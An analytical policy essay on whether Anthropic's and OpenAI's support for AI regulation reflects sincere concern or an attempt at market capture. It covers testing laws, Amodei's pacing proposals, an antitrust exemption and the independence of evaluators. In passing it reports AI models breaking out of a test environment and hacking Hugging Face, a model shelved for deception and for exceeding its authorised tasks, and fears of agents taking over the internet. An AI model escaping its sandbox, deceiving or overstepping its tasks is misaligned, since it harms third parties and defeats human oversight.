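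The test becomes less reassuring over time. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August 2026, so a rival would reach the $500 million limit when it was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's size. WIRED quotes an Anthropic official who found it hard to imagine a startup reaching the threshold, but notes that a handful of well-funded ones arguably could. Anthropic also suggests that the government might later replace the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do. That would have a good safety rationale, because dangerous models will become cheaper to train, but it would also bring in smaller companies if the government dropped the revenue limit at the same time. If Anthropic argued for keeping those companies exempt, or for paying for their tests, that would be much stronger evidence that it isn't seeking protection from competitors.

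The exemptions don't cover every important rival. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a careful regulator would be quicker to block one, and the large companies that release such models would lose most. Amodei says he wants to leave room for these models, but hasn't explained in detail how the rules would do so. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, whose developers offer some of the strongest free alternatives to Claude. He has a serious security argument for this, but Anthropic would also benefit commercially.

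### Products withheld and contracts lost

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

An insincere company would have sold Mythos immediately, unless it expected to gain more from the publicity. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year. If a general release would have raised that by a tenth, waiting two months cost the company almost $800 million. But the announcement also made Mythos famous, and the sacrifice may have been smaller than this estimate. Anthropic has acknowledged that it underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a company without enough computing power can't serve every customer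 anyway. The episode therefore counts somewhat in favour of sincere belief. Internal forecasts of the lost sales would make it more informative.

OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, a month before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A later version came out in November. OpenAI surely lost sales in between, but an insincere company might have done the same, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

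OpenAI had also paused parts of its training for two weeks that summer, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. The delay was costly, but any company whose product had just attacked another business would fear lawsuits and regulators. A pause before anything went wrong would have been stronger evidence of sincere concern.

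Anthropic's most expensive decision was to reject contract terms that would have let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the terms. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes lose business over a principle, but it is little evidence of whether they believe humans could lose control of AI, because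 the dispute was not about that.

Anthropic's support for regulation has also made it enemies in the government that regulates it. A company that backed state rules only as a business strategy would have had good reason to drop them once the White House objected. Anthropic instead gave $20 million to the cause four months after Sacks's attack. However, Newcomer and Dotan think its stance also helps it recruit and keep the best researchers, who are perhaps the scarcest resource in the industry.

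### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic included its warnings about AI in its S-1, the document that American companies must file before they sell shares to the public, which it published on 26 October 2026. If the warnings were only a lobbying tactic, we would expect the company to emphasize them to lawmakers and leave them out for investors, as the oil companies did with their complaints about renewable fuel. Nolan quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that the company also told investors its models might improve faster than its safety measures.

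Such warnings carry little legal risk in this setting, because shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk but seldom one that listed too many. Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages to them, so the emphasis reveals more than the presence of a warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that the company would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. Automated research of this kind is one of the four dangers for which Amodei wants compulsory tests. The company therefore told both investors and lawmakers about the danger, but it sounded more alarmed to lawmakers.

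Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company also feared investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff, but still expected to continue its political advocacy. A list of risks is the wrong place to look for signs of a moat strategy, such as a promise to investors that new rules would protect the company's market share. Better evidence will come from what executives tell analysts about competitors when a testing law is close to passing.

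Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of shares leaves the founders largely in control, but outside shareholders now have a reason to want either lighter rules or rules that favour Anthropic. The company's statements from before the listing are therefore better evidence of what it believes than its later ones. If it weakens its proposals over the next year without new evidence that the danger is smaller, an observer should suspect that shareholders or the share price influenced the change.

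### Verdict on belief

Anthropic's leaders very probably believe that advanced AI is dangerous. They held this view before it could make them money, they have lost business over related principles, and they have asked for a power that a regulator could use against their own next model. It is much less certain that they would favour the same rules if those rules hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. People who set out to build a dangerous technology have a strong motive to believe that careful companies should lead and that testing will be enough. Anthropic's leaders hold both beliefs, which I would call motivated until there is evidence otherwise.

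OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. Altman seems to have believed in the danger in 2015, and the company has since delayed products and paused training. Its record gives less reason to think that its leaders want binding rules soon, because they opposed or resisted most of the concrete bills and said each time that a federal law would be better. In June 2026 OpenAI did publish a plan for a federal law, with outside audits and tests for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan's most important requirements depend on testing methods that nobody has developed yet. An insincere company could safely endorse such a plan, but so could a sincere one that expected the methods to be developed.

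The verdict on Anthropic would reverse if private messages showed its executives calling the danger exaggerated. Its reaction the first time a regulator blocks one of its models will also be informative, and so will any statement it makes about what evidence would lead it to withdraw its proposals. OpenAI could strengthen its case by supporting a specific federal bill with penalties and continuing to support it after an amendment it dislikes.

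### Verdict on private gain

Anthropic has gained little from the laws it supported. SB 53 costs its main rivals about as much as it costs Anthropic, and startups are mostly exempt. Anthropic has probably gained more from its reputation for caution, which helps it hire researchers and perhaps win cautious customers. That gain doesn't depend on any rule, so it isn't rent from regulation. The testing plan could benefit Anthropic more, mainly at the expense of companies that release open-weight models.

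OpenAI would gain most from avoiding rules. A single federal standard would save it from having to obey many state laws, and a weak standard would benefit it far more. In 2026 the company also supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, which would help any company that expected lawsuits.

These estimates would change if a testing law came with long queues, high fees or thresholds that included young companies. The price of a test and the number of developers that abandoned a model because of it would be better evidence than anything the companies say about their intentions.

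### Verdict on captured outcomes

No American law yet gives frontier companies the protection that Sacks describes. There is no federal licence, and the state laws on frontier models apply mostly to the largest developers. The companies can therefore be accused at most of attempting protective capture, and the high thresholds in the state laws are evidence against even that.

Corrosive capture is more plausible. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed and those that copied industry practice passed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. But several academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and the governor objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. An accuser would have to show that the companies changed the governor's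 mind and that the public would have been better off with the bill. The industry also lost some of its biggest fights, including both attempts in Congress to limit state laws.

The governors' internal advice, the successive drafts of the RAISE Act, and the draft federal bill that members of Congress circulated in 2026 could each strengthen or weaken this verdict. The Institute for Law & AI describes the federal bill's main provisions as reporting duties like those of SB 53 and RAISE, plus regular audits by independent companies under a federal agency with $100 million a year. The evidence of corrosive capture will be much stronger if, after developers object, later drafts drop audits that the agency's experts had wanted. If the audits remain but only the methods of one or two large companies qualify, critics will have their first good example of protective capture.

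## Judging a proposed rule when the motive stays uncertain

A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks will profit if you believe it. But if you can see water dripping through the ceiling, the roofer's profit doesn't matter. Philosophers call it a circumstantial ad hominem when someone rejects an argument because of the speaker's interests instead of a fault in the argument. People who accuse companies of capture make this mistake easily, because showing that a company would profit takes work, and once they have done it their case can feel complete.

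A company's motive matters when the public has to take its word for facts that nobody else can check, or when the company will help write or run the rule. In the same way, a roofer's financial interest matters if the damage is under the tiles, where you can't see it, or if the roofer decides how much work the house needs and certifies the result.

The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* questions Amodei's motive, saying that his "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". The article then sets his motives aside and objects to letting the government block models that fail safety tests, because of what this would do to open-source developers. Critics have to prove that objection and Amodei's supporters have to answer it, whether or not he is sincere.

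### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

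His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
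- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

*'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the call, and Olson counts Google as a fourth supporter. They endorsed a direction, since the essay they were backing left most of the second step open.

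*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is much more specific than the first part. It outlines a law with five elements, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Testing would work much as in Amodei's June plan, but the government could block a model's training as well as its release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. A company would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. An agency would hold back models that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train, and thinks this far-reaching idea received the least attention.

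Amodei also wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These positions count against a simple capture story, because a company that wanted regulation for its own comfort would ask for the opposite. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state laws.

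Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A sincere company might stop at 14 days because it doesn't dare wait longer until its rivals have to follow, but the gap could also mean that Anthropic is asking for a sacrifice it doesn't expect to make. Investors were apparently not alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day.

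### The antitrust exemption

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce or when to release their products. If four companies agreed to hold back their next models for three months, a court might treat this like a cartel's limit on output. According to Lawfare, fear of antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and a coordinated pause is the sharpest form of this problem.

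Amodei's first essay said only that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies went further and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies' fear of lawsuits was realistic. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that a suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI, possibly harming paying subscribers. Endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but a company still has to pay lawyers to make that argument.

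In July, seven weeks before the essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced a bill to exempt such agreements, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons, theft by China or loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point earlier in the year secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

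The bill sets limits on joint delays. Before starting one, the companies must send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the restriction. If someone sues them, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies can't prove this, or if the agreement would probably increase the overall risk.

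But the companies only have to notify the department, not wait for its approval. The bill keeps their notices secret and has no expiry date. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts as conduct the bill doesn't protect. In the bill's text, however, that list applies only to the clause on sharing information. The clause on joint delays relies instead on the requirement that safety be the only purpose, perhaps because an agreement to delay can itself look like a boycott.

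### Would a slowdown freeze the leaders' advantage?

David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker thinks Amodei is sincere but would benefit from a slowdown. He also objects on political grounds, saying "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence".

Whether a waiting period would preserve a lead depends on whom it covers. Suppose two developers each need 120 days to build a new generation of model, and one is 120 days behind the other, so the leader is always one generation ahead. If both have to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, each generation takes up to 210 days. The follower still finishes 120 days after the leader, but the lead narrows because the follower now has an equally advanced model for 90 of every 210 days. If the law exempts the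 follower, it overtakes the leader, finishing its second new generation 60 days before the leader finishes its own.

That is the best reply to Sacks and Gurley, but it applies only to the waiting period. A follower with little money may not survive until its next model. The power to block training worries me more than the wait, because an agency might accept only the leader's safeguards. Olson also raises the possibility that governments might restrict Chinese open-weight models if China doesn't take part. Some American companies use those models to save money and avoid depending on the frontier companies. Such a ban would protect the leaders far more than a 90-day wait would, so it would need its own evidence of danger.

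Sacks also said that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He pointed out that they face lawsuits if their products cause a damaging attack, and that customers want reliable models anyway. He is partly right, as Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed training show. However, a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe may come too late, or the damages may exceed what any company could pay. Part 2 also answers Sacks's complaint that companies wanted official approval to replace their liability, since Amodei now asks for both.

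### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

In the same post, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), written from the anti-monopoly side of American politics, calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Past cases give reason for suspicion when competitors agree on safety or pollution measures. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. American engineers also used safety as an excuse to ban competitive bidding among themselves. They argued that low bids would lead to dangerous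 buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

The carmakers delayed a safeguard, whereas Amodei wants to delay dangerous capabilities until the safeguards are ready. An outsider who sees only a joint schedule may not be able to tell which kind of delay it is. Motive matters here because the companies would hold the evidence and design the restriction.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the best case for the antitrust exemption. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reportedly avoided even discussing how to counter Chinese developers who copy American models by collecting their answers. Advance clearance from the Justice Department often takes months. Guidance from federal agencies would help, but it can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law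 should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies were still so uncertain that Congress passed an explicit exemption the next year.

The people who wrote the article helped develop the proposal, and they disclose this. Their interest doesn't make their claims false, and most of the claims can be checked. The cybersecurity precedent supports an exemption for sharing information much better than one for joint delays, because a warning about an attack doesn't keep a product off the market. I find it hard to accept their conclusion that abuse is "highly unlikely", because the notices are secret. A small developer harmed by an agreement might never learn that it existed, and so might never sue.

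The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a statutory exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily. Another thought direct regulation was the best policy. Direct regulation would remove much of the problem, because companies that obey a waiting period set by Congress don't need to agree on one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to permit joint testing and information sharing without giving up the core principles of competition law. That seems easier to defend than an exemption for joint delays, which makes sense mainly as a temporary measure while Congress works on a law.

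### Would the evaluators stay independent?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also believes that Amodei means what he says but still objects to the plan. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and fines are possible, but an AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf doubts that evaluators who stayed would remain independent, because someone who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from Enron.

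Part 2 partly meets the first objection, since Amodei asks for evaluators to be written into law. But the banking comparison is less reassuring than either he or Karpf suggests. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who had legal power over the banks they worked in but deferred to them anyway. Legal power therefore isn't enough if examiners spend years inside the same bank.

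Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and how fast they are improving. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Olson reports that sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

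METR's publications are the best evidence on the other side. In November 2026, METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in August and said it understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. That month METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

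An organisation that Anthropic controlled would probably not have published these criticisms just as Anthropic was selling shares to the public. But the main finding, though awkward for the risk report's writers, also supports Amodei's case for pacing, because he had said in September that AI progress was speeding up dangerously. METR would show more independence if Anthropic let it publish evidence that a danger Amodei had stressed was small, or that Anthropic had broken a commitment.

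The redactions matter more than METR's friendships. Outsiders can't check Amodei's claim of acceleration themselves. With METR's estimate, the public no longer relies on Anthropic's word alone, but it still relies on METR's description of data that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic may have had a good reason to redact the data, but an evaluator that answered to a regulator could have shown it to officials without giving it to competitors.

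### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture in *Tripartism* (1991). The law would give a public-interest group access to everything the regulator knows, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right as the regulator to sue a company that breaks the rules. The group could then see if the regulator did the industry a favour. The industry might capture the group too, so other groups must be able to compete for its place.

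American law lets a representative of the miners accompany government inspectors, a right that unions are well placed to use. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Alison Morantz (2013) compared underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010 and found that unionised mines had 13 to 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 28 to 83 percent fewer deaths. This is some evidence that having miners' representatives watch inspectors improves safety, but not proof, because unionised mines may differ in other ways and unions do much more than watch inspectors.

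There are candidates for this role. In a September letter, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. Some groups will be closer to the industry than others. Encode AI, for instance, signed the letter and also supports the antitrust bill, which Google also backs. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments. Fewer of its members would have careers to protect, and they could reasonably decide how much risk to accept, but they would need experts to inspect a training run.

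The strongest evidence concerns who pays the evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

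The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what central payment would achieve without random assignment and rechecking. An AI law should therefore copy all of the changes. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is safe. The money could come from a levy on frontier companies, but Congress should set the amount. The American drug regulator depends heavily on fees from drug companies and negotiates the terms with them every five years, which gives them some influence over how it works.

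Governments also need their own experts to tell officials when an evaluator is wrong. Britain has hired such people at its AI Security Institute. According to Just Security, the institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability by mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. With that estimate, officials don't have to accept a company's account of how soon a dangerous ability will spread. But the institute has relied on companies' cooperation for early access to models, so expertise works best alongside a legal right to inspect.

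Size thresholds protect small firms but have drawbacks. Startups dispute whether limits of $500 million in revenue really spare them, according to Lawfare. Companies may also avoid growing past a limit. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. To avoid this, a levy or reporting duty could increase gradually with revenue. For the most dangerous capabilities, paying for a small developer's tests would be better than exempting the developer.

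An expiry date forces a rule's supporters to defend it again with new evidence, but it can also end a good rule by accident. Congress set its 2015 exemption for sharing cybersecurity information to expire after ten years, and the exemption lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 during a budget dispute. An AI law could reduce that risk by requiring a review a year before the deadline. An expiry date suits the exemption for joint delays better than the duty to accept evaluators, because companies might abuse the exemption without anyone outside noticing.

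Publishing drafts lets outsiders see who changed a rule. Publishing only at the proposal stage can be too late, as in Wagner's example of the company that gave the Environmental Protection Agency a 300-page draft, so an agency should also publish what companies send it beforehand. The Defense Production Act, which the government used in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, is a precedent for making joint agreements public. It requires public notice, records of meetings and monitoring by the antitrust agencies, and agreements expire after five years. I don't know of good evidence that such publicity prevents abuse, but it makes abuse easier to prove.

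### The proposal with safeguards

| Part of the plan | Current version | What the safeguards would change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has let them in voluntarily; Amodei wants a legal duty | The agency assigns and rotates them, a levy pays them, and they wait two years before joining a company they evaluated |
| Secrets in their reports | Anthropic redacts | The agency sees everything and decides what the public may not see |
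| Common standards | Companies and governments work them out together | The agency decides, with a public-interest group in the room, and publishes drafts and company submissions |
| Power to block training | A qualified agency or licensed testers | Any method that achieves the required safety is acceptable; the agency has a deadline and its own experts, and helps small developers pay for tests |
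| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days in law | Applies only at the frontier and expires after three years unless Congress renews it |
| Joint delays | The Senate bill requires a secret notice | The Justice Department must approve each delay and publish a summary; the ban on price-fixing and boycotts covers delays; the exemption expires after two years |
| State laws and liability | Amodei would mostly keep both | No change |

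Most of these changes would cost an honest company little. Suppose the levy paid 40 evaluators $1 million a year each, enough to compete for good engineers. The $40 million total would be about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's $65 billion in expected annual revenue. Salaries that high would largely remove Karpf's objection about pay. The tests themselves could be far more expensive, so the cost checklist would still apply to them.

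The changes would most affect a company that wanted protection, because it could no longer choose its evaluators, make its own methods compulsory or arrange a delay that its smaller rivals never heard about. A company that wanted only safety might still object to some of them. For example, it could reasonably fear that attackers would learn from a published summary which weakness the companies were trying to fix. The department could then allow a short period of secrecy. Anthropic's response to such amendments would be worth recording, but Congress could adopt them without knowing the company's motive.

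Coordination with China is harder to protect in this way, because no American agency can assign evaluators to a Chinese company. The waiting period should therefore be set without assuming that China will cooperate, and Congress should ask its own experts how much of the American lead would be lost with each extra month. If only the frontier companies can make that estimate, Congress will have to consider their motive again.

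The evaluators also depend on the company to show them its models. Anthropic, or any other developer, could keep its most worrying results in a project the evaluators didn't know about. The law would need heavy fines for hiding a model and protection for employees who report a hidden one.
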